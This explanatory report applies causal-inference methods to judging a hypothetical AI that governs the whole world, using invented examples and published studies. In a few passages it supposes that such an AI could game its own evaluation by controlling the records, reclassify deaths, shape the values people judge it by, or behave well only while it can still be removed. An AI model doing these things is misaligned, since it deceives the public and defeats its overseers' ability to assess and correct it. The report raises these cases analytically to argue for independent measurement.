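# Judging an AI that governs the whole world when there is no second world to compare

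## Why a governed world leaves nothing to compare it with

A sovereign AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may reach far into the future. The term comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AI systems into "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the main ones: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts without waiting for commands. The guide notes that this definition would also cover an AI that does an office job and has no ambition to control the world. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean an AI system with open-ended authority to pursue goals across the whole world, rather than a list of assigned tasks. The handover is the date on which that authority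 begins.

Judging whether a sovereign AI governs well requires knowing what difference its rule makes. Life may improve after the handover for reasons unrelated to the AI, or it may get worse when it would have become worse still without the AI. The question is manageable for the other castes in Bostrom's scheme, because a user can put the same question to two oracles, or hold back a command from a genie and see what happens. A sovereign AI in charge of everything leaves no part of the world outside its rule for comparison. Bostrom's scheme does allow a sovereign to offer previews of what it will do, but a preview describes only the governed world and doesn't show what would happen without the AI's rule.

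### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians handle questions of this kind with potential outcomes. They start from a unit, which is whatever a policy acts on: a patient, a school, a country. A potential outcome is the value that some outcome would take for that unit under a given policy, whether or not anyone adopts the policy. Here the unit is civilization. Let Y(1) stand for the outcome in the governed world, and Y(0) for the outcome in the counterfactual world, meaning the world as it would have gone under a stated alternative to the AI's rule. The total effect is the difference between them at the same date:

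total effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Imbens and Rubin's textbook, *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, illustrates the idea with the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. George Bailey wishes he had never been born, and an angel shows him the world in which he never was. In that world, his brother drowned at eight, and a court convicted the local pharmacist of manslaughter over a wrong prescription that George would have caught. George is the only person who sees both worlds, and the effect of his absence is the difference between their entire courses of events.

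Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is now its usual name. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe a policy's effect on that unit. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the old one. Holland emphasised the word "observe". We may still be able to learn a good deal about the missing outcome by combining evidence from elsewhere with assumptions, and most of applied statistics consists of attempts to do so.

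An invented example shows the size of the gap. Suppose that preventable causes kill 20 million people a year at the handover. The toll had been falling by 0.4 million a year for twenty years, from 28 million. Five years after the handover it stands at 15 million. Supporters of the AI will point to the drop of 5 million, but that drop is a sum of two quantities:

15 − 20 = [15 − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − 20]

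The left bracket is the total effect in year five, and the right bracket is the change that would have happened anyway. Y(0) appears in both and cancels out, so we can't tell from the observed drop how much of it each bracket accounts for. If 15 million people would also have died that year without the AI, its rule had no effect on the toll. If 12 million would have died, its rule caused 3 million additional deaths. If 22 million would have died, its rule prevented 7 million deaths. Projecting the earlier trend forward is one way to estimate Y(0), but it requires new assumptions.

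### Two ways round the problem, and where they stop

Holland distinguishes a statistical and a scientific solution. The statistical one gives up on the effect for a single unit and goes after the average effect over a population. Some units get the policy, others do not, and the analyst compares the two averages. This works only if the groups would have fared alike under the same policy. Holland shows the error in the simple case where the policy does the same thing to every unit:

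difference between the groups = true effect + (the treated group's average without the policy − the untreated group's average without it)

If the treated units were healthier to begin with, the term in brackets looks like a benefit of the policy. Assigning the policy by lottery removes this term except for chance differences, which shrink as the population grows.

Comparing the averages of treated and untreated groups requires a population that is, in Holland's words, "large" and does not consist of one or two units. After a handover, the treated group contains the whole of civilization and the untreated group is empty. An empty group has no average, so the comparison can't produce even a rough estimate. Randomizing the handover with a coin toss wouldn't help, because there would still be only one observation.

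Even records of other civilizations would not be enough to judge the AI that governs this one. Suppose an archive covered a hundred civilizations, half of them randomly assigned to rule by a sovereign AI. Comparing the two halves would give the average effect of AI rule across the hundred. Holland warns that when effects vary widely from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. To apply the average to this civilization, an evaluator would have to assume that the effect is roughly the same in every civilization.

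The scientific solution relies on things staying the same instead of on large numbers. One version assumes unit homogeneity, meaning that two units would respond identically to each policy. The analyst can then treat one, leave the other alone and take the difference in their outcomes. Laboratory workers make this assumption believable by preparing their specimens to look alike in every relevant respect, but there is no second civilization to compare with ours.

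The other version uses one unit twice, as people do when they flick a light switch to see whether it controls a lamp. Holland identifies two assumptions behind this inference. Temporal stability holds if the outcome under a policy does not depend on when the policy is applied. Causal transience holds if the earlier condition does not change the unit in a way that affects the later measurement. Both are plausible for a lamp, unless it also flickers when nobody touches the switch.

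Neither assumption is plausible for civilization. In the invented example, temporal stability fails before the AI arrives, since preventable deaths under human rule were 28 million at one date and 20 million at another. Causal transience fails as well, because human rule leaves behind hospitals, trained nurses, debts and half-finished projects. A vaccination campaign that began three years before the handover may deliver most of its benefit under the AI, and a before-and-after comparison would credit the AI with it. Imbens and Rubin are stricter. In their framework, the same object at a different time is a different unit, and treating the two as one mistakes an assumption for a definition. On that reading, the world before the handover is a separate world that resembles the missing one to an unknown degree.

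### Control, replication and everything else that changes

"There is no second world" covers three separate deficits, and evidence that would repair one may leave another as it was.

Without a control group, we cannot observe Y(0), the outcome if the AI had not taken over. A single duplicate Earth, split off at the handover and left to its human governments, would let us observe it.

Adding a single ungoverned Earth for comparison would not make up for the lack of replication. Suppose that in year four a dangerous virus emerges by chance on only one of the two Earths. The difference in deaths between them would then reflect both the AI's influence and luck, and with only one pair of worlds we couldn't tell how much was luck. We would need to repeat the handover to the AI many times to see how much the results vary. Replication without a control would also be inadequate. We could learn a great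 deal about life under the AI from a hundred governed Earths, but we couldn't measure the AI's effect without an ungoverned Earth to compare them with.

Confounding is the trouble that comes from other changes after the handover that bear on the same outcome. The Connecticut speeding crackdown of the 1950s is a well-studied case of a government judging itself in these conditions. Late in 1955, a record year for road deaths in that decade, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every convicted speeder would lose their licence for at least thirty days. Deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor claimed forty lives saved. Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, set out six rival explanations for a fall of this kind:

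- some other event, such as a dry year with less rain and snow on the roads;
- a long-run process, such as better roads and better medical care;
- greater caution among drivers who had read about the previous year's toll;
- a change in how officials counted deaths;
- ordinary fluctuation from year to year;
- regression, the tendency of an extreme figure to be followed by a less extreme one.

Campbell and Ross found the weather explanation implausible and saw no sign that the counting had changed. Regression to the mean was harder to dismiss, because the 1955 figure was the highest in their series and the fall that followed was less than half the size of the rise just before it. The bad year had also very likely provoked the crackdown. A civilization might similarly hand authority to an AI after a pandemic or a war, and the following years would look better under almost any government.

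Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, returned to the case and concluded that the crackdown had done some good after all. He also observed that a political unit usually applies a reform everywhere at once, which leaves only the record of earlier years for comparison. Connecticut at least had neighbouring states whose road deaths an analyst could compare with its own.

An evaluator who tries to isolate the effect of the AI's rule by subtracting the effects of all other changes needs to know what would have happened without the AI. John Stuart Mill described this kind of subtraction in 1843 as the method of residues, and Holland regards it as nearly a definition of a causal effect. Suppose a new malaria vaccine appears two years after the handover. The effect of the AI's rule, given the vaccine, is the outcome with both minus the outcome with the vaccine alone. Nobody can observe the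 second outcome, because it belongs to a world that has the vaccine but not the AI. Earlier trials may show that the vaccine saves a million lives a year when human agencies distribute it. If it saves two million under the AI's distribution, the extra million comes from the combination, and subtracting the vaccine's whole contribution would leave out that extra million. If the AI's own laboratories developed the vaccine, the vaccine is part of the AI's effect and the evaluator should not subtract it at all. The evaluator therefore has to know which changes would have happened without the AI before deciding what to subtract.

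Separating the effects of an AI's rule from other changes would be hardest in the conditions in which people expect a sovereign AI to appear. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes, as an assumption rather than a forecast, a transition in which cheap and generally intelligent machines replace almost all human labour. It includes a flood of innovations in medicine, energy and transport, and economic growth perhaps several orders of magnitude faster than today's. If an AI took over government during such a transition, medicine would be changing at the same time, partly because of the same advances in AI.

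### Why countries do not count as separate units

To use the world's nearly two hundred countries as a sample, an analyst needs the no-interference assumption, which is that the policy applied to one unit does not affect the outcomes of any other. A spillover, an effect of the policy on places or people not directly under it, breaks this assumption. Agricultural researchers have long known about this problem, and they leave strips of unfertilised ground between test plots so that fertiliser from one does not leach into the next.

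Imbens and Rubin show what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose two people with headaches are in the same room, and each can choose whether to take an aspirin. If one person's complaining can prolong the other's headache, each has four potential outcomes instead of two, one for every combination of choices. The number doubles with each additional unit, so with ten regions, each governed by the AI or not, every region has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential outcomes. The total effect depends on only two of them per region, the outcome when the AI governs all ten regions and the outcome when it governs none. Neither can be observed in a partly governed world, where the ungoverned regions buy medicines from the governed ones, sell them grain, catch or escape their epidemics, and make policy with a very capable neighbour in mind.

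The usual remedy for spillovers is to compare units large enough to contain them. Researchers who suspect that pupils affect one another compare schools, and researchers who study infectious disease may compare whole communities. A sovereign AI has authority over everything, so the only unit large enough is civilization itself. The no-interference assumption then holds trivially, because there is no other unit to interfere with, but the sample size is one. Using smaller units increases the sample size but allows spillovers between them. Much of the work on partial substitutes for a second world consists of finding a tolerable balance between these two problems.

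### Without the AI, but with what in its place

So far Y(0) has stood for the outcome "without the AI", but more than one world could fit that description. Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Imbens and Rubin give the example of the claim that a woman got a good job because she went to college. The claim compares her job with the one she would have had otherwise, so it is unclear until someone specifies whether she would have joined the army or an artists' colony instead.

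"Without the AI" is less clear than that. It could mean that human institutions carry on as they were, that they do so with help from weaker AI systems that advise and do research but hold no authority, or that a different sovereign AI takes charge. Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that the angel from the film could reveal the death toll in each of these worlds, to compare with the 15 million in the governed one.

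| Comparison world | Preventable deaths in year five | Total effect of the AI's rule | Choice the comparison informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human institutions as they were | 18 million | −3 million | Whether to bring AI into government at all |
| Human institutions with weaker AI | 16 million | −1 million | Whether to give an AI authority or only use its advice |
| A different sovereign AI | 13 million | +2 million | Which AI to put in charge, or whether to replace this one |

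All three effects are correct, though they differ even in sign. An advocate who quotes the top row and a critic who quotes the bottom row are answering different questions, so better data would not settle their disagreement.

The middle row is arguably the right ordinary standard. A society able to build a sovereign AI would already have many lesser systems, and it would be very unlikely to discard them if it decided to keep its own government. If we compare the sovereign AI with unaided human institutions, we therefore attribute to its authority benefits that advice alone might have brought. But the middle world may not have been achievable. If competition between firms or states was going to put some sovereign AI in power regardless, only the bottom row describes a choice that anybody had. Holland's framework does not settle this, because it requires only that the unit could in principle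 have been under either policy, not that anyone could have brought that about in practice. Comparison with an unattainable world still yields a well-defined effect, but it is a poor guide to what people should have done.

Choosing a row also leaves many details unspecified. Besides no interference, Imbens and Rubin's stability assumption requires that a policy come in a single version, or at least that its versions lead to the same outcome. "Human institutions with weaker AI" covers both a world of close international cooperation and a world of arms races, which would have very different death tolls. The description has to specify which institutions, which systems and from what date. Imbens and Rubin treat the clarity of a causal claim as a matter of degree, and each added detail makes the claim somewhat clearer.

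### Fixing the measure before the handover

Everything above assumes that the 15 million figure is sound, but a government that rules the whole world also keeps the world's records. Campbell and Ross point out that administrative reforms very often change how records are kept, which can make it impossible to draw valid conclusions about the reforms' effects. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over counting them from the local police. When Orlando Wilson reformed the Chicago police, the recorded rates of most crimes rose dramatically, presumably because officers reported more of them.

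Neither case involves deceit, and in both, better records made matters look worse. A sovereign AI that counted deaths more thoroughly than its human predecessors could likewise make its own rule look worse than it was. But errors can also make matters look better, and governments have a motive to let them. Campbell observed that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, and that vague evidence and poor comparisons help them keep that control. He was writing about human officials with careers to protect. Whether a sovereign AI would share the preference depends on its goals, but it would certainly have the opportunity to act on it, because no statistical office would be outside its control unless someone had set one up beforehand.

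The AI could lower the toll of preventable deaths just by changing which deaths count as preventable. If its health service reclassified a million deaths a year as unavoidable, the toll would drop from 15 million to 14 million with no life saved. The toll could also rise without any manipulation, because more deaths become preventable as medicine improves. A system that discovered many cures might therefore report a rising toll.

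A harder problem is that the AI can change the values people use to judge their lives. Suppose people's average rating of their lives rises from six to eight out of ten over a generation in which the AI has shaped schooling, news and entertainment. The AI has also shaped what people mean by a ten, so the rise could reflect better lives, lower expectations, or a liking for the AI that the AI instilled. Evaluators could remove this influence by judging both worlds by the values people held at the handover. But values would have changed under human rule too, and few people now would want the standards of 1900 to decide whether the twentieth century went well. Deaths are a cruder measure than satisfaction, but they depend much less on people's values.

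For these reasons evaluators have to choose the outcome measure before the handover, while the AI has no say in it. In the invented example, they would list the causes of death that count as preventable with the medicine of that date. They would also appoint a body outside the AI's control to count the deaths and to recode a sample of later death certificates under the old rules. A measure chosen so early will miss harms and benefits that nobody foresaw, but it does ensure that a later figure of 15 million is counted by the same rules as the 20 million recorded five years earlier.

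## Forecasting the missing world from the past

Once evaluators have decided how to count preventable deaths, their obvious source of evidence about the world without the AI is the record of human government before the handover. A forecast-based counterfactual projects that record forward to estimate the missing outcome, Y(0). This method requires no second world or ungoverned region, but it assumes that, without the AI, the future would have continued the past in some way that a statistician can model.

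### Fitting, projecting and subtracting

To estimate the handover's effect, an analyst fits a model to the data from before the handover, projects it past that date, and subtracts the projection from what happened. The analyst then repeats the procedure on earlier dates, when there was no handover, so the estimated effect should be close to zero.

The oldest version is the interrupted time series. It fits a straight line to the record and allows the line to jump or change slope when the policy begins:

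Y(t) = a + b·t + c·P + d·P·(t − T) + noise

T is the date of the handover, and P is 0 before it and 1 after it. The jump is c, the change in slope is d, and the effect after h years is c + d·h. In the invented example, the toll fell by 0.4 million a year before the handover. Suppose it then fell by 1 million a year, from 20 million to 15 million over five years. Then c is 0, d is −0.6 million a year, and the estimated effect after five years is −3 million.

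To know how far to trust that figure, the analyst has to say how the toll varies from year to year. One simple model is a random walk with drift:

toll this year = toll last year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, here −0.4 million. Let the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 million. In a random walk, a shock is permanent. If an epidemic ruins a region's hospitals, the next year starts from the higher toll and the decline resumes from there. The forecast for year five is 20 − 5 × 0.4 = 18 million, so the estimated effect is again 15 − 18 = −3 million. The 95 per cent margin around a forecast h years ahead, in millions, is:

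margin = 1.96 × 0.5 × √(h + h²/20)

The h under the root comes from the new shocks that accumulate each year. The h²/20 comes from error in the drift, which the analyst estimated from only twenty yearly changes. That error is added again in every year of the projection. At five years the margin is about 2.5 million, so if the model is right, the AI's rule prevented between about 0.5 and 5.5 million deaths that year. At twenty years the forecast is 12 million and the margin is about 6.2 million, so the AI would have to cut the toll to less than half the forecast for anyone to distinguish its effect from zero.

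These margins depend heavily on the assumption that shocks are permanent. If each shock affected only its own year and the toll then returned to the trend line, the margins would hardly grow.

| Years after the handover | Forecast toll | Margin if shocks are permanent | Margin if shocks last one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 million | 1.0 million | 1.1 million |
| 5 | 18 million | 2.5 million | 1.1 million |
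| 10 | 16 million | 3.8 million | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 12 million | 6.2 million | 1.5 million |

Real shocks probably lie between these extremes, and twenty annual figures are too few to distinguish a permanent shock from one that fades over a decade or two. An analyst who assumes that shocks are short-lived will report a precise answer at twenty years, but that precision depends on an assumption the record can't confirm. The straight line can also describe the trend only over a limited period, because it reaches zero preventable deaths after fifty years and then goes negative.

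### Trying the method on dates when nothing happened

Before relying on the −3 million, an analyst can test the model by pretending that the handover happened earlier. Suppose the toll was 24 million ten years before the real date, and a model fitted to the ten years before that projects 22 million for five years later. If the toll was actually 22.5 million, the "effect" of the imaginary handover would be half a million deaths, well inside the 2.7 million margin for a ten-year record. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024) recommend such placebo estimates in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*. A placebo estimate near zero gives some reassurance, but it means only that the data have not contradicted the model's assumptions.

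The length of the record limits these trials. If we use the first ten years of a twenty-year record for fitting, the remaining ten allow two five-year trials that don't overlap. The record is too short to test a twenty-year forecast, where the margin is widest.

A conformal test turns the same idea into a formal procedure for a single series. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, developed it for cases in which only one unit receives the policy. It works as follows:

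1. The analyst states a hypothesis about the effect in every year after the policy, for instance that the AI changed nothing.
2. The analyst removes the supposed effect from the later data. If the hypothesis is true, what remains is the series that the world would have produced without the policy.
3. The analyst fits a model to the whole adjusted series, before and after the policy date, and records how far each year departs from it.
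4. The analyst shuffles these departures in blocks along the timeline and counts how often the final years look at least as unusual as they really did. That share is the p-value.

Running the test on many hypotheses and keeping those it does not reject gives a confidence interval. Fitting the model to all the years matters when the record is short. In simulations with nineteen periods before the policy, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that fitting the model to those periods alone badly distorted the test's error rate.

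The invented example has twenty yearly changes before the handover and five after it. Sliding the block of five along the timeline gives 25 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/25, or 0.04, however much good or harm the AI has done. The test also assumes that the policy leaves the pattern of shocks unchanged, but a sovereign AI could easily change it. If its rule made the toll more erratic without altering the average, the test would too often find an average effect where there was none.

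Chernozhukov and colleagues applied their method to Rhode Island, where a judge unexpectedly decriminalised indoor prostitution in 2003, and found a significant fall in gonorrhoea among women. But they could use other states as donors (untreated units that help predict the treated one), and a world governed entirely by one AI has no donors.

### Forecasting every country separately

Botosaru and colleagues designed their method for policies that cover everybody and therefore leave no control group. They fit a simple time trend to each unit's own history, project it forward, and average the gaps between outcomes and forecasts:

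estimated effect = average over all units of (observed outcome − forecast outcome)

The forecasts need to be right only on average across units, so that those that are too high cancel those that are too low. Botosaru and colleagues show that simple trends meet this condition for a large class of processes, including random walks, even when the record is short and the analyst has no correct model of the fluctuations. If the outcome also follows a fixed trend, however, the fitted curve must be at least as flexible as that trend. In the invented example, a flat projection of 20 million would put the AI's effect at −5 million instead of −3 million.

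An evaluator could apply this to the world's nearly two hundred countries, but the forecast errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose each country's forecast has a typical error of 10 per cent. If the errors were independent, the average over 200 countries would have a typical error of only 0.7 per cent. If half of the variance came from shocks common to all countries, the typical error of the average would be 7.1 per cent, and adding a thousand more countries would barely reduce it. Botosaru and colleagues therefore assume that no unforecastable shock hits every unit after the policy begins. A pandemic or a world recession would violate that assumption.

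They suggest two fixes. The first is a control group exposed to the shock but not to the policy, which doesn't exist under a sovereign AI. The second is another outcome that the shock affects and the policy does not. Such an outcome is also hard to find, because a shock like a pandemic affects trade, travel and schooling, and the AI governs all of them.

### When every region feels the policy

Forecasting has an advantage over comparing regions. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, explain it by giving each unit a potential outcome Y(d, s), where d records whether the unit is under the policy and s measures its exposure to other units that are. The baseline is Y(0, 0), the outcome with no policy anywhere.

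Once a policy has wide spillovers, even ungoverned regions no longer show the baseline Y(0, 0), the outcome with no AI rule anywhere. Every region showed it before the policy, so a model fitted to that earlier data forecasts Y(0, 0), and the average gap between outcomes and forecasts is the total effect. The calculation doesn't require knowing which regions affect which others. But it can't separate the effect of the AI's rule inside a region from the effect on that region of its rule elsewhere, because the earlier data contain no examples of partial exposure.

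Celli and colleagues list three conditions. The first is that nobody reacts to the policy before it starts, which is hard to believe when everyone can see the handover coming. Governments might stop building hospitals or start stockpiling weapons. Ending the record at the last date before people could respond avoids this problem but makes the forecast less certain. If news of the handover broke three years ahead, the forecast for year five would have to reach eight years beyond a seventeen-year record. With the same drift, the estimate would still be −3 million, but the margin of error would grow from 2.5 to 3.4 million, so the range would include zero.

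The second condition, structural stability, requires that the process behind the baseline would have continued unchanged after the policy date. A projection of the past gives the toll under human institutions as they were. If weaker AI would have brought that toll down to 16 million anyway, as in one of the comparison worlds above, the estimate of −3 million is two million too favourable to the sovereign AI, and the statistical margin does not include this error.

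The last condition is that the past contains enough information to predict the baseline closely. After the handover, the analyst can't update the forecast with new data on incomes or hospital beds, because the AI's rule has already affected them. The forecast for every later year therefore relies on the same data from before the handover. This is why Celli and colleagues recommend forecasts mainly for short-term effects and warn that the conditions are hard to sustain over long periods.

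They tested the methods on simulated policies, using a real map of 3,109 American counties. In each run, 200 randomly chosen counties received the policy, which raised their outcome by 5 units. Every county also gained 1.2 units for each neighbour under the policy. The true effect, averaged over all counties, was 0.772 units.

Comparing counties worked almost perfectly when the analyst knew which counties were neighbours. When the analyst instead guessed which counties were exposed, based on whether county centres lay within 30 kilometres of each other, they missed nearly nine in ten of the affected counties outside the policy. The comparison then captured less than half of the true effect. Two forecasting methods, a machine-learning model and the simple trend of Botosaru and colleagues, were off by only 0.028 and 0.058 on average, however the analyst identified exposed counties. In a further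 simulation, spillovers reached every county, so the comparison had no unaffected counties to use as controls and could not be run. The forecasts' average errors stayed just as small.

Those averages are over 200 simulated histories, but civilization has only one. Single forecasts varied around the truth with a standard deviation of about 0.6, almost as large as the effect itself, compared with 0.017 for the comparison that used the correct map. Separate local errors nearly vanish when averaged over more than three thousand counties, so almost all of this variation must come from shocks that the simulation applied to every county at once, which forecasting can't subtract as a comparison between counties does. The simulation also kept the baseline process stable, so we can't learn from it how often that condition holds in practice.

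Celli and colleagues then turned to a real case from Buenos Aires. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in July 1994, the government posted police at Jewish and Muslim institutions. An earlier study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky had found that car theft fell by about 75 per cent on the protected blocks relative to other blocks, but could not rule out that thieves had simply gone elsewhere. The new analysis covers 876 blocks, 37 of them protected, and gives these estimates for August, in monthly thefts per block:

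| Blocks | Forecast-based effect | Effect from comparing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | −0.049 | −0.035 |
| One block away | −0.035 | −0.085 |
| Two blocks away | +0.064 | +0.023 |
| Further away | +0.041 | Assumed to be zero |
| All blocks | +0.029 | −0.011 |

Measured against the forecast, the police moved more crime than they prevented, and the area had about 25 additional thefts that month. Comparing blocks with each other gives a small overall reduction that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By both methods, blocks two away fared worse than blocks further off by 0.023 thefts. Much of the disagreement concerns the distant blocks, where theft rose above its forecast. The comparison assumes that this rise would have happened anyway, while the forecasting method attributes it to the police.

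Celli and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a stable baseline over two months, and most of their placebo estimates were small. But the record began in April 1994, so the model had no data from an earlier August, and an ordinary seasonal rise in car theft would look the same as displaced crime. An evaluator of a sovereign AI would face this ambiguity over decades, without even a disputed set of distant blocks for comparison.

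### A vaccine in the handover year

Suppose now that the malaria vaccine from the earlier example comes into use in the handover year itself. Write A for the AI's contribution to the toll in year five and V for the vaccine's. The forecast of 18 million assumes neither, so:

15 = 18 + A + V, and therefore A + V = −3

Any pair of effects that adds up to −3 million deaths fits the record equally well. The AI may have prevented all three million deaths, or the vaccine may have. The vaccine may also have prevented four million while the AI caused one million. We can't tell which from the record, because the AI and the vaccine are both absent in every year before the handover and both present in every year after it. Waiting longer only adds more years with both. Reducing the forecast's margin from 2.5 million to zero wouldn't separate their effects either.

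If the vaccine had arrived two years later, the toll might show a second bend then. Attributing that bend to the vaccine would still require assuming that the AI's own effect was developing smoothly at the time. Without that assumption, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the series, such as earlier trials of the vaccine or a simulated counterfactual that models how malaria spreads.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a small version of the same problem. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the company asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. The right comparison would be an identical laboratory whose researchers work without AI. None exists, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies on a forecast. The company combines many benchmark results into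 one capability index, fits a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and checks where newer models fall. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95 per cent interval 158.0 to 167.3), which put it above the old line. Anthropic did not read this as acceleration beyond what it had already seen with Mythos Preview, though it called the picture inconclusive.

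A model could be above the trend line because of AI assistance, more computing power, more staff or a good idea. The trend can't be used to separate these causes, so Anthropic also draws on internal estimates of productivity and measures of how much its staff use AI. It concludes that AI speeds up the work meaningfully but less than doubles the overall pace, with most of the gain in engineering rather than research judgement. The attribution to AI depends on these internal measures, some of which the company withholds for competitive reasons. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on some unpublished results from this monitoring. Even a reviewer with full access would be checking estimates of what the staff would have achieved without AI, which nobody has observed.

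### The decline of large wars since 1945

The closest historical parallel to a worldwide change of government may be the settlement that followed the Second World War. There have been fewer large wars between states since then, and historians call this period the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether the decline reflects a real change in what causes wars or only luck.

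*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, a later chapter by the same researcher (Clauset, 2019), sets out the method using 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. It counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

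Halving the rate is weaker evidence than it looks because wars are so irregular. Their sizes follow a power law, in which most values are small and a few are enormous. Clauset illustrates this with an imaginary population of Americans whose heights have the real average but follow a power law. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones, and would learn little from such a run about how tall the next person would be.

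To see what chance alone would produce, Clauset simulated histories in which nothing changed in 1945. He kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. A peace like the real one is therefore typical when the risk of large wars stays constant.

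Clauset then extended the simulations into the future to see when the post-war pattern would become too unusual to put down to luck. The pattern would have to hold for about another century after 2003. If no large war began anywhere after that year, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset gave the range as 100 to 140 years and added that a model that included who fights, where and why might shorten the wait.

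The efforts to prevent war after 1945 may still have worked, because there have been so few large wars that the test has little power to detect a moderate improvement. Clauset concludes that any change can't have been dramatic, but he also acknowledges substantial evidence for a real trend towards peace from studies of what makes war less likely. A sovereign AI that halved the rate of large wars could govern for a century and a half before this kind of test detected the change.

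*Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, is more dismissive, arguing that wars are so widely spaced that a few quiet decades mean nothing statistically. It compares belief in the long peace to the fallacy of the Texan sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. It also quotes a nineteenth-century writer who cited almost forty years of peace as proof that wars were dying out, even though a new one had just begun. A handover date fixed in advance would remove some of this danger, because evaluators could not pick the starting year after seeing the results. They would still have to choose a measure. As Clauset points out, dividing war deaths by world population almost always produces a decline, because the population has grown so fast, but there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

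Even if the peace lasts until 2103 and passes the test, we would not know which factor caused it. Nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from 1945, and alliances, trade and democracy all spread in the decades that followed, so a longer peace could not separate their effects, as with the vaccine and the AI. The global total may also hide opposing regional trends. Clauset suggests that wars may have become rarer among the European powers but more common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that these shifts may even have influenced one another. If so, a flat global figure would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

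### Disasters that have not happened

The hardest outcomes to forecast from a record are those that it hardly contains. Suppose that thirty years pass after the handover without a global catastrophe. If the annual risk is p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of thirty clean years is (1 − p)³⁰. The largest risk that the record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would still produce such a run one time in twenty:

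(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.095

Thirty years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with an annual risk of nearly 10 per cent, which would make a catastrophe more likely than not within seven years. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take 299 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about three thousand.

This bound concerns only the governed world. To credit the AI with having made the world safer, an evaluator also needs to know what the risk would have been without it, and the quiet years are very weak evidence of the difference. If human governments would have run a risk of 1 per cent a year, they would have had a 74 per cent chance of the same clean record. If the AI's rule had tripled that risk to 3 per cent, the chance of thirty clean years would still be 40 per cent. Similarly, in Clauset's model, wars at least as deadly as the Second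 World War occur roughly once every 161 years, so a government that did nothing to prevent them would have a more than 80 per cent chance of avoiding one for three decades.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. A sovereign AI might become more dangerous as its capabilities grow, or might behave well only while people can still remove it. Thirty good years would then be even weaker evidence about the thirty-first. The annual toll of preventable deaths leaves out the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet occurred, so an AI could take large risks with civilization and still keep deaths below the forecast of 18 million every year until one of those risks led to disaster.

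## Building a synthetic control from parts of the world

A synthetic control is an average of untreated places, called donors, weighted to match the treated place before the policy began. It fixes the main weakness of forecasting, which is that a forecast made at the handover can't allow for later events, such as a pandemic that begins three years on. The same pandemic affects the donors and the governed world, so comparing them removes whatever it did to both alike. However, the method requires places that the AI does not govern.

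### Choosing the weights

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, set out the procedure for a single treated unit:

1. The analyst lists the donors and the characteristics to match, such as earlier values of the outcome and other things that predict it.
2. Each donor j gets a weight wⱼ. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to one.
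3. The analyst picks the weights that make the mismatch before the policy as small as possible.
4. The analyst keeps those weights fixed and follows the weighted average past the policy date.

In symbols:

mismatch = Σₘ vₘ (X₁ₘ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₘ)²

estimated effect in year t = Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

X₁ₘ is the treated unit's value for characteristic m, Xⱼₘ is donor j's value, and vₘ is larger for characteristics that predict the outcome well.

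Suppose three small regions stay under human government after the handover, and the AI's rule elsewhere doesn't affect them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the world's population stays at 10 billion, so that 20 million preventable deaths is a rate of 200 per 100,000 people.

| Preventable deaths per 100,000 | Ten years before | At the handover | Five years after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
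| Governed world | 240 | 200 | 150 | |
| Region A | 300 | 260 | 220 | 0.5 |
| Region B | 180 | 140 | 110 | 0.5 |
| Region C | 240 | 180 | 175 | 0 |
| Synthetic control | 240 | 200 | 165 | |

An average of A and B with equal weights matches the world exactly at both earlier dates, and any weight on C would make the match inexact. The estimated effect is 150 − 165 = −15 per 100,000, or 1.5 million fewer deaths in year five. The effect estimated from the forecast in the previous section was twice as large.

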